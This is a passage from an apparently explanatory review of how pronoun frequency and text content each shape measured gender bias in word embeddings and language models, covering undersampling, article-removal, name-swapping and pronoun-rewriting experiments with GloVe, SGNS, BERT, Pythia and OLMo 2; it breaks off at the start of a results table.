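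Researchers could adapt this matching to the undersampling test. They would start again from the full Wikipedia and, for every sentence with "he" that the test deleted, delete one without "he" from an article with similar categories. This would remove text on much the same topics but leave "he" common. If the bias scores moved in this corpus too, the change of topic would be responsible.

Even if the balance of topics stayed the same, some target words would lose more text than others. "Goalkeeper" might lose 40% of its occurrences and "recipe" hardly any. The vector for "goalkeeper" would then come mainly from sentences without "he", and the other words in those sentences may have less in common with the usual neighbours of "he". This could make "goalkeeper" look more female, but it could also make its vector less similar to the vector for "she", because sentences about women and men share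 much of their biographical vocabulary.

To check this, researchers could compare target words that lost many sentences with equally common ones that lost few. If the loss of male contexts caused the shift, the words that lost the most should have moved the most. The group's results for individual words are evidence against this explanation, though they cover only 15 words. With GloVe, the direction of the shift depended on a word's frequency rather than on whether people rated it masculine, feminine or neutral. "New" and "art" moved towards female along with "war", although there is no obvious reason they would have lost more male contexts than most words.

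Researchers could avoid all of these side effects by leaving the sentences in place and relabeling most mentions of "he", as in the pseudoword experiments. Swapping the pronouns would also keep the rest of each sentence, but it would be less suitable because it moves men's contexts to "she", and a test of frequency has to keep the contexts of "she" the same. Swaps are useful for studying the influence of content. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions to test how language models acquire gender bias.

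### Too few mentions and too few runs

At 10,000 mentions of "he", the scores could also shift because there is too little evidence about the word, rather than because of its frequency itself. Sampling single sentences at least spreads the mentions over many articles. If Valentini and colleagues had kept or deleted whole articles, a few long biographies could have dominated the contexts of "he".

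Researchers could copy the surviving sentences to test whether the bias scores change because "he" occurs less often or because it occurs in fewer different contexts. They would take the corpus from the third cut and include each remaining sentence with "he" 100 times. "He" would again occur 1 million times, as it does after the first cut, but in no more than 10,000 different contexts. If the bias scores returned to the values measured after the first cut, the number of occurrences would be the cause. If they stayed at the values measured after the third cut, the cause would be the lack of varied contexts.

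Valentini and colleagues also do not mention repeating the deletions or retraining with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested how much the seed matters in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained SGNS and GloVe with 32 seeds on each of three corpora, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia. The intraclass correlation between runs, which is 1 if they agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for most target words. With SGNS on the Wikipedia text, it was below 0.5 for only one in 10,000 common English words and one in 1,000 words of the full vocabulary.

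This makes it unlikely that the choice of seed moved whole groups of common target words. However, Du and colleagues did not undersample pronouns in their corpora. They also found that scores were less consistent for less frequent target words, so the vector for "he" may vary more between seeds when the word is undersampled.

Which sentences are deleted could affect the embeddings more than the random seed does. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings 50 times on the same documents and 50 times on random samples of them, drawn with replacement. With all four training methods they tested, including SGNS and GloVe, word similarities varied more across the random samples. In embeddings trained on opinions from a US appeals court, the nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" suggested viability and abortion in one run, and prisons and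 family visits in another. They recommend averaging over several samples, especially for small corpora.

Their corpora were much smaller than Wikipedia. The court opinions came to about 20 million words. Most of the Wikipedia vocabulary should therefore be more stable, but a pronoun with only 10,000 mentions has no more data than a moderately common word in a small corpus. The appropriate control is to repeat the deletion several times at each target count and train each corpus with a new seed. The spread of the group means would then include error from both the choice of deleted sentences and the seed. Training a few more embeddings on one of the corpora with different seeds would show how much of the spread comes from the seed alone.

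### Target words that changed frequency group

The filter dropped target words that changed frequency group. This keeps the groups comparable, but it selects words by an effect of the deletion. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against this practice. Their example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers look only at students with little interest in politics after the class. The class will have made some students interested, so the uninterested ones who took it are an unusually hard-to-reach group. They may vote less than uninterested students who never took the class, even if the class did no harm. Of 75 experiments in leading political science journals, 35 selected or adjusted for something the treatment could have affected.

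The undersampling test is less vulnerable than the civics example. Each target word has a score in every corpus, and the group dropped the same words from all of them, so each remaining word is compared only with itself. The filter can't create a shift among the remaining words, but it does make them less representative.

If each group covers a tenfold range of frequencies and words are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, a word that loses 40% of its occurrences has about a 22% chance of dropping into a lower group, compared with about 2% for a word that loses 5%. The filter therefore tends to remove the words for which the loss of male contexts would matter most. Valentini and colleagues do not say how many words it removed. The gender test had 4,384 target words left, while the tests of ethnicity and affluence, which involved deleting much less text, had 4,641 and 4,617. The filter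 probably removed most of the roughly 250 words missing from the gender test.

Researchers can fix this by grouping words according to their frequency in the full Wikipedia and using the same groups for every corpus. Deleting sentences would then not change which group a word belongs to.

### Nearly all of the text disappears in the first cut

Most of these concerns about altered text have a good answer. Together, the cuts remove at most 15% of the corpus's sentences, and the first cut alone removes up to 14%. (The share of tokens removed may be somewhat higher if those sentences are longer than average.) The second and third cuts together remove at most 990,000 sentences, or 1.3% of the corpus. The corpora with 1 million and 10,000 mentions of "he" are therefore almost the same text, although "he" is 100 times rarer in the second.

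The changes in PMI illustrate this well. The table below follows the invented word that would lose 40% of its occurrences if every sentence with "he" disappeared, in a corpus that would lose 12% of its tokens:

| Corpus | How many times rarer "he" is than in the full Wikipedia | Share of x's occurrences deleted so far | Change in PMI(x, he) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 12 | 36.6% | +0.34 |
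| Second cut | 118 | 39.7% | +0.38 |
| Third cut | 1,180 | 40.0% | +0.38 |

Most of the loss of "his" and "him", mixed sentences and biographical text also comes at the first cut. If these losses caused the shift in bias scores, the scores should have jumped at the first cut and then barely moved, whereas a shift caused by the frequency of "he" could have continued through the second and third cuts. Valentini and colleagues report that the scores of common words rose as the frequency of "he" fell, and that GloVe reversed some rankings once "he" was rare enough. This suggests that the scores kept moving after the first cut, but the paper does not give the group means in numbers. It would be useful to publish the size of each step, because a shift between the first and third cuts is much better evidence of a frequency effect than a shift between the full Wikipedia and the first cut.

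The tests of ethnicity and affluence also suggest that altered text didn't cause the gender shifts. "European" occurs about 380,000 times in the full Wikipedia and "poor" about 162,000 times, so even the deepest cuts removed at most 0.5% and 0.2% of sentences, respectively. These cuts can't have changed Wikipedia's general content much, and they had little to do with men's biographies. Yet Valentini and colleagues found that the scores in each frequency range varied in much the same way as the gender scores. It would be a strange coincidence if two different causes had produced such similar shifts.

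This reply makes the loss of male contexts, biographies and mixed sentences an unlikely explanation for any large shift after the first cut. A shortage of evidence could still explain such a shift, because the shortage gets worse with every cut. The reply also doesn't make up for the missing repeat runs.

### No corpus with equal numbers of "he" and "she"

The undersampling test is less informative about ordinary corpora than about extreme ones. The first cut turns the male majority into a female majority of about the same size, with no balanced corpus in between. The test therefore shows that frequency can change bias scores, but not how much of the bias measured in the full Wikipedia is an artefact of its male majority. Nadkarni and colleagues make the general point that a property of the training data can have a causal effect on a model without being the only cause.

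Estimating the artefact from the first cut requires assuming that the scores change steadily between the full Wikipedia and that cut, which nobody has shown. On a logarithmic scale, equal numbers of the pronouns would lie almost exactly halfway between the two, so a steady change would mean that half of the shift was due to the natural imbalance between the pronouns. For example, if the mean score of common words rose from −0.06 to +0.02, it would be about −0.02 with equal numbers, and frequency would account for −0.04 of the original −0.06. Most of the text also disappears in this part of the test, so the reply about nearly identical corpora does not apply.

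The affluence test comes closer to a balanced comparison. In the full Wikipedia, "poor" is about 1.8 times as common as "rich". The first cut removed less than 0.1% of sentences but lowered that ratio to 1.15. The difference in affluence scores between those two corpora is therefore a fairly clean estimate of the natural imbalance's effect. That estimate doesn't carry over directly to gender, where the imbalance is larger and the words are far more common.

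For gender, researchers could delete sentences with "he" until about 3.35 million mentions remained, matching the number of "she"s left. This would remove up to 11% of sentences. They could also make a second corpus from the full Wikipedia by duplicating random sentences with "she" until the counts matched. The first corpus would have less text about men than the full Wikipedia, and the second would have more text about women. If both gave similar bias scores, the difference between those scores and the scores in the full Wikipedia would be a good estimate of the artefact.

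## How much of the bias comes from what the text says?

Undersampling is meant to make a pronoun rarer without changing its contexts. Other researchers have instead changed what the text says about women and men and then retrained the embedding. These edits often change the measured bias, so contexts are clearly one of its causes. It is harder to say how much of the bias contexts explain, partly because most of the edits also change word frequencies.

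### Removing the most influential articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced the bias of an embedding back to individual documents. They define a document's differential bias as

Δ = B(w) − B(w̃)

where w is the embedding trained on the whole corpus, w̃ is the embedding trained without the document, and B is the WEAT effect size. If leaving out one newspaper article lowered the effect size from 1.14 to 1.10, that article's differential bias would be +0.04.

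They worked with Simple English Wikipedia (29,344 articles and 17 million tokens) and with New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 (1.4 million articles and 976 million tokens). Retraining GloVe without each article in turn was out of the question, so they estimated the changes with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Removing an article lowers some co-occurrence counts, and a word's old vector then no longer minimises its part of GloVe's loss. The slope and curvature of the loss show roughly where the new minimum lies:

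w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ and g̃ᵢ are the slopes of word i's part of the loss before and after the removal, both measured at the old vector, and Hᵢ is a matrix that describes the curvature. For the newspaper corpus, GloVe has about 86 million adjustable numbers, too many for a full curvature matrix. Brunet and colleagues therefore treated the neighbour vectors and the constants as fixed. Each word then has its own 200-by-200 matrix, and only the 32 words in the gender test need one.

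That test compares science words with arts words by their similarity to male and female words. A second, harmless test compares musical instruments with weapons by their similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words. Brunet and colleagues trained ten baseline embeddings for each corpus with different random seeds. The gender effect size averaged 1.14 for the newspaper, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between seeds, and 0.96 for Simple Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The influence of a single article is too small to distinguish from this variation, so they removed articles in sets of 10 to 10,000 and trained five new embeddings for each set.

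Only 2 of 36 sets of random articles changed the effect size significantly, about as many as chance would produce at a threshold of 0.05. By comparison, 38 of 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence changed it significantly, and the other two contained only ten articles each. The predictions closely matched the results of retraining (r² of at least 0.985).

Removing the 10,000 newspaper articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also cut the effect size in word2vec (CBOW) from 1.35 to 0.11. The effects of most of the 50 most influential articles made sense to a human reader. For example, obituaries of male scientists increased the bias, while an article headlined "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it. Some influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves, so second-order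 associations must also matter.

These results are strong evidence that contexts affect measured bias, but they are not evidence against a frequency effect. Removing 10,000 random newspaper articles cuts the occurrences of every word by about 0.7%, whereas the first cut in the undersampling test removed more than 90% of the occurrences of "he". The random sets therefore could not show what happens when a pronoun becomes rare.

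Differential bias also can't measure what share of the total bias comes from the text. In Simple Wikipedia, removing 300 articles, or 1% of the corpus, lowered the gender effect size by 187%, which reversed its sign. Removing a different 300 raised it by 84%. Some articles raise the score and others lower it, so removing a few from one side can change the score by more than its original value.

### Why rare words moved most

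Many of the most influential newspaper articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest science word and the rarest female word in the test. When Brunet and colleagues removed articles, rare words moved most relative to the other test words, and the logarithm of a word's frequency predicted how far it moved (r² = 0.828).

In the 2021 Wikipedia, for example, deleting 570 mentions each of "hers" and "her" would remove 10% of the contexts of "hers" but only 0.015% of those of "her". Both words have the same weight in a WEAT average, so a search for influential documents will tend to find ones that contain rare test words. This may be why the 25 articles that did most to reduce the bias include one about two equity firms buying the department store chain Neiman Marcus.

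So frequency affects this test too, but somewhat differently than in the undersampling test, where the deletions were random. Here the content of the removed articles can determine which direction a word moves, and the word's rarity determines how far.

The targeted removals must also have made "astronomy" and "hers" rarer, which might have changed the effect size even without a change in content. The article list in the appendix of Brunet and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that rarity was the main cause. Astronomy or astronomers appear in the headlines of 7 of the 25 articles that most reduced the bias, and of 6 of the 25 that most increased it. Removing either group makes "astronomy" rarer, but the predicted effects on the bias are opposite, whereas rarity alone should move the bias the same way in both cases. A direct control would remove random articles that mention each test word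 as often as the targeted articles do.

### Deleting stereotypical sentences

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, deleted sentences based on their content. To reduce bias, they removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper. To increase it, they removed sentences that went against the stereotype, such as one about a man with the same job. They never removed more than 5% of a corpus. In other runs, they adjusted the finished vectors instead.

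One study tested whether WEAT predicts bias in systems that use the embeddings, such as programs that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. It found no reliable correlation across hundreds of trained models. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the two kinds of measurement had covered different stereotypes. When they took word lists from the applications' own test data, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others. A bias score can therefore change without a corresponding change in how a system treats people.

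These experiments are less useful for finding where a bias score comes from. Deleting sentences that contain both "she" and "housekeeper" removes a stereotypical context, but it also makes both words rarer.

### Swapping women and men

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps every sentence in the corpus and adds a second copy in which each gendered word on a list is replaced by its counterpart, so "a woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "a man cleaned the kitchen". *It's All in the Name*, by Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, tested this method and several variants with CBOW embeddings on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news text.

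Adding the swapped copy gives "he" and "she" much the same contexts, but it also makes them equally common. In the 2021 Wikipedia, each would occur about 15.3 million times. If the bias falls, either change could be responsible.

However, one variant allows a cleaner comparison. Swapping only words such as "he" and "woman" leaves first names unchanged, so "Tom" keeps all its associations with business and sport. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore also swapped names. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US social security records and paired each male name with a female name that was about equally common and about equally specific to one gender. Matching on frequency was important because a rare female name that replaced "James" everywhere would appear almost entirely in men's contexts and become a new marker of them.

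"He" and "she" are about equally common whether or not the names are swapped, so their frequency can't explain a difference between the two versions. The effect sizes were:

| Corpus | WEAT test | Original text | Gender words swapped in a copy | Names swapped as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Art and maths | 1.32 | 0.67 | −0.49 |
| Gigaword | Arts and sciences | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| Gigaword | Career and family | 1.74 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
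| Wikipedia | Art and maths | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Wikipedia | Arts and sciences | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| Wikipedia | Career and family | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.65 |

Swapping the names lowered the effect size in all six rows, which is good evidence that the contexts of names contribute to the bias. The fall is unsurprising in the career and family test, which uses first names as its gender words. The other two tests use pronouns and words such as "woman", whose contexts the first swap had already balanced, so names must have influenced those scores indirectly, through shared neighbours.

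If the swap were perfect, "he" and "she" would be interchangeable, as would the other pairs, and neither contexts nor frequency could produce a consistent bias. It is therefore puzzling that some values remain high, such as the effect size of 1.58 for the art and maths test on Wikipedia. One likely reason is that English gender words don't form neat pairs. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", and "his" to both "her" and "hers". Another is that a tiny leftover difference can still produce a large effect size. The raw differences in cosine similarity would show whether much bias remained.

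Hall Maudslay and colleagues preferred a version that swaps the gendered words in a random half of the documents instead of adding a swapped copy of the corpus, because duplicating a corpus gives it unnatural word statistics. When names were swapped too, this version reduced how strongly the 1,000 most gendered words clustered by gender, by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. But a classifier could still tell in 88.9% of cases whether a word had leaned male or female in the original Wikipedia embedding. Some of that information may have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, "engineer" and "car" would probably be close to each other even in a world without gender bias.

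### Writing gender out of the text

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) made a more radical edit in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*. They merged pairs such as "he" and "she" into single tokens and trained CBOW on the result. They then sorted 91 stereotyped professions into two clusters and checked how well these matched the male and female stereotypes, with 50% meaning no match. The match was 58% in the original embedding and 60% after merging. Masking common first names instead also gave 58%. They conclude that names carry more of the bias than gendered words do, but differences this small are within the variation between runs. The original embedding also had hardly any stereotyped clustering to remove, probably because the corpus was small.

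In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy rewrote a corpus of 250 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia. A rule-based program replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and replaced 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, for example "fireman" with "firefighter". They trained one CBOW embedding on the original text and one on the rewritten text.

Since the rewritten corpus no longer contained "he" or "she", the researchers had to test for bias with words such as "man" and "sister". The program had no reason to replace these words, so their frequencies should have stayed about the same while their neighbours changed. For instance, "woman" and "nurse" no longer shared "she" as a neighbour. If the bias fell, a change in the frequency of the gender words would therefore be an unlikely explanation, which is an advantage over swapping.

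The raw WEAT score, before dividing by the standard deviation, fell in all five gender tests:

| Test | Raw score before | Raw score after | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: career and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| Science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Male and female professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
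| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.18 |

In two of the tests, the raw score fell but the standard deviation fell even more, so the effect size rose. Anyone who looked only at effect sizes would conclude that the rewriting had strengthened the association of science with men.

Bartl and Leavy also ran tests unrelated to gender, which can serve as negative controls. The raw score fell by 7% for flowers and insects and by 5% for instruments and weapons, so the 5% fall for science and arts is not convincing. The 22% fall for professions is more convincing, but with only one embedding per corpus we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. At face value, replacing the pronouns and 91 nouns left more than three quarters of the raw bias in every gender test. Much of the remaining bias could still come from the text, since the rewriting didn't change names or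 words such as "mother".

### Comparing the vectors with the corpus

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, left the text alone and compared how gendered words were in Wikipedia with how gendered they were in SGNS vectors trained on it. Their measure is the dot product of a word's vector with a vector of length 1 that points from one gender word to the other:

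g(x) = x · (she − he) / ‖she − he‖

If SGNS reproduced the PMI values perfectly, and some further assumptions about its geometry held, this would equal

C · log [ P(x | she) / P(x | he) ]

where C is a constant for each pair of gender words. The logarithm is the PMI-based bias score, so the formula gives the value each word ought to have according to the corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues averaged over ten pairs, including "woman" and "man" as well as "she" and "he". In the table below, positive values mean female, as elsewhere (the paper uses the opposite sign), and the rows for groups give the average size of the lean regardless of direction.

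| Word or group | In the corpus | In the SGNS vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gender-neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| "nurse" | +0.190 | +1.047 |
| "king" | −0.058 | −0.200 |
| "doctor" | +0.135 | +0.059 |

On average, neutral words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the corpus, but "nurse" was more than five times as gendered in the vectors and "king" more than three times. "Doctor" was less gendered in the vectors than in the corpus, so the amplification is an average tendency that doesn't hold for every word.

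The constants in the formula are estimates, but an error in them would tend to scale the corpus values for all words alike, so it could not easily explain why stereotyped words became more gendered and neutral ones didn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to second-order association. "King" and "man" share many neighbours, and when the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every PMI value, words with shared neighbours end up closer together than their direct co-occurrence would justify. On this explanation, SGNS exaggerates an association that comes from the text.

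The result for neutral words could still be consistent with the undersampling test, in which common words shifted together, because an average of absolute scores can hide such a shift. If one word scores +0.10 and another −0.10, moving both by −0.05 gives +0.05 and −0.15, and the average absolute score is still 0.10. Averaging the signed scores separately for common and rare words would show the frequency effect more clearly.

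Ethayarajh and colleagues also use dot products, whereas the usual bias score uses cosines, and they show that this choice can change the result. Suppose a word's vector has length 2 and a dot product of 3 with both "she" and "he", which makes the word unbiased by their definition. If the vector for "she" has length 4 and the one for "he" has length 5, the cosines are 0.375 and 0.30, and the usual bias score is +0.075. Because a vector's length depends on how often its word occurs, they conclude that WEAT can treat an unbiased word as neutral only if the gender words are equally common. They add that this often goes unnoticed because paired gender words have roughly equal frequencies in most corpora. In Wikipedia, however, the frequencies of "he" and "she" are not roughly equal.

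This argument supports the idea that frequency can distort a score, but it doesn't explain the undersampling results. In Wilson and Schakel's experiment, common words had longer vectors. If that is also true of the pronouns, a word with equal, positive dot products with both pronouns should lean towards the rarer one, as in the example. With SGNS, common target words leaned towards the more common pronoun instead, so something must also have changed the directions of the vectors.

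### Can contexts and frequency both be right?

The two explanations are easier to reconcile because the experiments measure different things. Undersampling shifted the average scores of whole groups of words. WEAT compares one set of target words with another, so a shift that affects both sets equally cancels out. If science words average −0.06 and arts words +0.02, the difference is 0.08, and it remains 0.08 if every score rises by 0.05. Contexts could therefore explain most of the difference between science and the arts even if pronoun frequency largely determined whether either set leaned male or female. The shift doesn't cancel out when one set is much more common than the other, because the frequency effect then differs between them.

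None of these studies estimates how much of the total bias comes from each cause. The closest is a side result from Brunet and colleagues, who calculated WEAT effect sizes for 2,000 random sets of words, both in GloVe and in uncompressed vectors of PMI values (with negative values set to zero). The PMI vectors accounted for 72.5% of the variation in the GloVe results. Some of the other 27.5% must be random variation between training runs, and some must come from the remote associations that GloVe picks up, so it can't all be attributed to frequency. Even two embedding methods don't agree perfectly, as GloVe and word2vec effect sizes had an r² of 0.803, only slightly higher than that of GloVe and PMI. Where methods agree, part of the reason could be a distortion that affects both.

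A better estimate would require an edit that removes the difference between the contexts of "he" and "she" but keeps their frequencies. One way is to randomly relabel every occurrence of either pronoun in Wikipedia, making it "he" with a probability of 77% and "she" with a probability of 23%. Both words would be about as common as before, but their contexts would differ only by chance. If the scores still leaned male on average over several repetitions with SGNS or GloVe, the cause would have to be frequency.

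Suppose common words averaged −0.06 in the original Wikipedia and −0.04 after the relabelling. Frequency alone would then be enough to produce two thirds of their average lean. The other third would be a fair estimate of the contribution of contexts only if the effects of frequency and contexts are additive. They may not be, because a rare pronoun's vector is more sensitive to its contexts than a common one's. Researchers could check this with a balanced corpus, which the undersampling test lacks.

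## Does the same test work on language models?

Researchers could undersample "he" in a language model's training text, but they would need a different bias score and much more computing power. Two experiments on gender bias in language models swapped pronouns in the training text instead of deleting sentences. Their results are good evidence that training text affects a model's bias, but they can't show whether the number of mentions matters by itself.

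### A different vector in every sentence

A language model gives "he" a different vector in each sentence and at each layer. To calculate a bias score from cosines, researchers must choose the sentences and the layer, and different choices can give different scores.

Researchers can also measure bias in the model's predictions instead of its vectors, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to "he" and "she" in a sentence about a nurse. But then a frequency effect isn't necessarily a distortion. Suppose that "she" is twice as likely as "he" in sentences about nurses and half as likely in sentences about engineers. If "she" became four times as common everywhere, the odds of "she" would be 8 to 1 for nurses and 2 to 1 for engineers, so a good model would predict "she" in both cases. The stereotype would be just as strong as before, since the odds for nurses would still be four times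 the odds for engineers. But a bias score that counted how often the model chose the stereotypical pronoun would fall from 100% to 50%.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Valentini and colleagues could train an SGNS embedding on a desktop computer in a few hours. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that training a model like BERT once takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and BERT, which Google released in 2018, is tiny by today's standards. Researchers therefore either train very small models or restart a larger one from a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and repeat only a short stretch.

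### Common words in BERT

The first studies of frequency in contextual vectors used existing models rather than retraining, and checked whether common and rare words had different kinds of vectors. Those models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) collected BERT's vectors for 500 words in ten sentences each. For each word, they measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The radius tended to grow with the logarithm of the word's frequency in BERT's training text (correlation 0.63), so the vectors of common words were more spread out. Common words were also harder to recognise from their vectors. A simple classifier that had seen one vector per word misclassified 3% of vectors for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, but 40%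 for words with more than 10 million.

Common words tend to have more senses and appear in more varied sentences, which could explain the spread. As a control, Zhou and her coauthors put country names into identical sentences, such as one about visiting the country to try its food. The spheres for African countries were still 13% smaller on average than those for North American ones. In a similar test with random words, a classifier predicted from a word's vector which of 30 sentences the word came from. Its error rate was 4.5% for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences and below 0.07% for words with more than 100,000. The vectors of common words therefore seem to contain more information about the rest of the sentence.

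This control makes the test sentences the same, but "Canada" and "Uganda" still differ in both context and frequency in BERT's training text. Undersampling "Canada" would remove the ambiguity between these two differences.

A follow-up study, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022), tested whether frequency affects cosine similarity, which matters more for bias scores. It used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labeled each pair by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. Even when the meaning was the same, the word's two vectors were less similar if the word was common. Frequency explained 13% of the variation in these cosines, and the effect remained after controlling for the number of senses. Among the most common tenth of the words, experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs,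 but a cutoff on the cosine classified only 25% as the same. In another dataset, frequency explained 6% of the variation in similarity between different words.

This is the reverse of the pattern in static embeddings, where very common words were the most similar to each other. If the effect extends to pronouns, a common target word in BERT might move away from the more common pronoun instead of towards it. The direction may differ in other models. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) found that rare names were less similar to each other than common names were in the last layer of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for a specific task.

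### Rare first names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) came closer to studying gender bias in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, which covers 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They estimated how often each name occurred in the models' training text, using reconstructions where the original wasn't public. In Wikipedia, the median was 28,455 occurrences for white men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names.

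To keep the sentences the same, they collected 1,000 Reddit comments that mention someone called Taylor and replaced "Taylor" with each name in turn. Rarer names had more similar vectors across the comments, with rank correlations between −0.52 and −0.76 depending on the model and layer. This agrees with what Zhou and her coauthors found for other words in BERT.

Wolfe and Caliskan also calculated a WEAT-style score for each name, using short sentences with little content, such as "This is" followed by the word. The more common a female name was, the more strongly it was associated in BERT with family rather than career (rank correlation −0.55). The correlation was −0.33 in XLNet and close to zero in GPT-2 and T5. In a test of racial bias, rarer minority names seemed less pleasant in BERT when the test used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words (correlation 0.49), but the correlation was close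 to zero with eight words of each kind (−0.02).

The gender result may arise because the training text contains more evidence of gender for a common woman's name such as "Jennifer" than for a rare one. BERT would then associate the common name more strongly with whatever the text associates with women. In that case, the content of the stereotype would come from the text, and the name's frequency would determine how well BERT had learned to apply it.

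Language models are also more likely to split rare names into pieces, because they split words outside their vocabulary. The pieces have their own vectors and appear in other words too. BERT kept 62% of white men's names whole but only 8% of Black women's names. Anyone who undersampled a name would need to keep the vocabulary fixed, or the name might be split as well as become rarer.

The paper's explanation for its results has also lost some support. Wolfe and Caliskan argued that the models had overfitted rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which the names appeared in training. Part of their evidence was that a model's first vector for a name differed more from its later ones when the name was rare. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a programming error in this measurement. After he corrected it, the correlations between this difference and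 frequency were no longer statistically significant. The erratum doesn't affect the correlations of frequency with bias or with similarity across comments.

### Replacing "he" at the end of training

To find out what causes bias, researchers have to change the training text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this easier in *Pythia* by publishing 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All were trained on text in a known order, and each has 154 public checkpoints. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore resume training from a checkpoint, change the text that comes next, and compare the result with the original model.

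Biderman and colleagues restarted the training of four of the models with 21 billion of the 300 billion tokens (7%) left. They replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones and changed nothing else. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried replacing pronouns in the last 21% of the tokens.

They measured bias with two benchmarks. WinoBias consists of sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and their version counted how often the model preferred the stereotypical pronoun for a profession. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of similar sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns the more stereotypical one a higher probability.

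The WinoBias score fell in every model that Biderman and colleagues retrained. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from choosing stereotypical pronouns more often to choosing the opposite ones more often. Bias on CrowS-Pairs fell too, mostly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. But those scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the model's bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. Scores on a test of general language ability fell only slightly.

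The change had a clear effect even though it came late in training. If the training text had the same 3.4 to 1 ratio of "he" to "she" as Wikipedia, replacing every "he" in the last 7% would only lower the overall ratio to about 2.6 to 1. The model may have adapted more to its most recent text, which no longer contained "he", than to the overall counts. An experiment that changes only the end of training can't be compared directly with undersampling, which changes the corpus from the start.

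Biderman and colleagues write that their setup let them "isolate the effect of pronoun frequency". The setup ruled out differences in text order and training settings. But "she" also appeared in all the contexts where "he" had been, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of context.

The largest model's result suggests that both mattered. On a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped questions, a model that always preferred "she" would score about 50%. A general preference for "she" could therefore remove a stereotypical bias but would not normally reverse it. A clear reversal would require the model to shift towards "she" more for some professions than for others.

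### Rewriting documents for OLMo 2

In October 2025, Nadkarni and colleagues built on the Pythia experiment but changed only the documents that seemed relevant to the bias. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text and checkpoints are public.

They also used WinoBias, but had the model pick which profession a pronoun referred to, in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They took the profession to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. Each of the 783 sentences comes in two versions that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. They defined bias as the model's accuracy on the versions that fit a stereotype minus its accuracy on the versions that go against it. They used US labour statistics to classify professions as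 male or female.

The experiment had three stages:

1. They selected the sentence pairs on which the model showed bias at a particular checkpoint, meaning that it answered the stereotypical version correctly and the other one incorrectly.
2. In the text that the model had read just before that checkpoint, they found the documents that mentioned the professions concerned.
3. They swapped the stereotypical pronouns in those documents for pronouns of the other gender, went back to the previous checkpoint and trained the model on the altered text.

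They ran separate experiments for male and female stereotypes, making the pronouns female for male-stereotyped professions and male for female-stereotyped ones. They used a grammar program to choose whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". The pronoun did not have to refer to the profession, so a document about an engineer and her brother could also match.

| Model | Stereotype | Training steps repeated | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
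|---|---|---|---|---|---|
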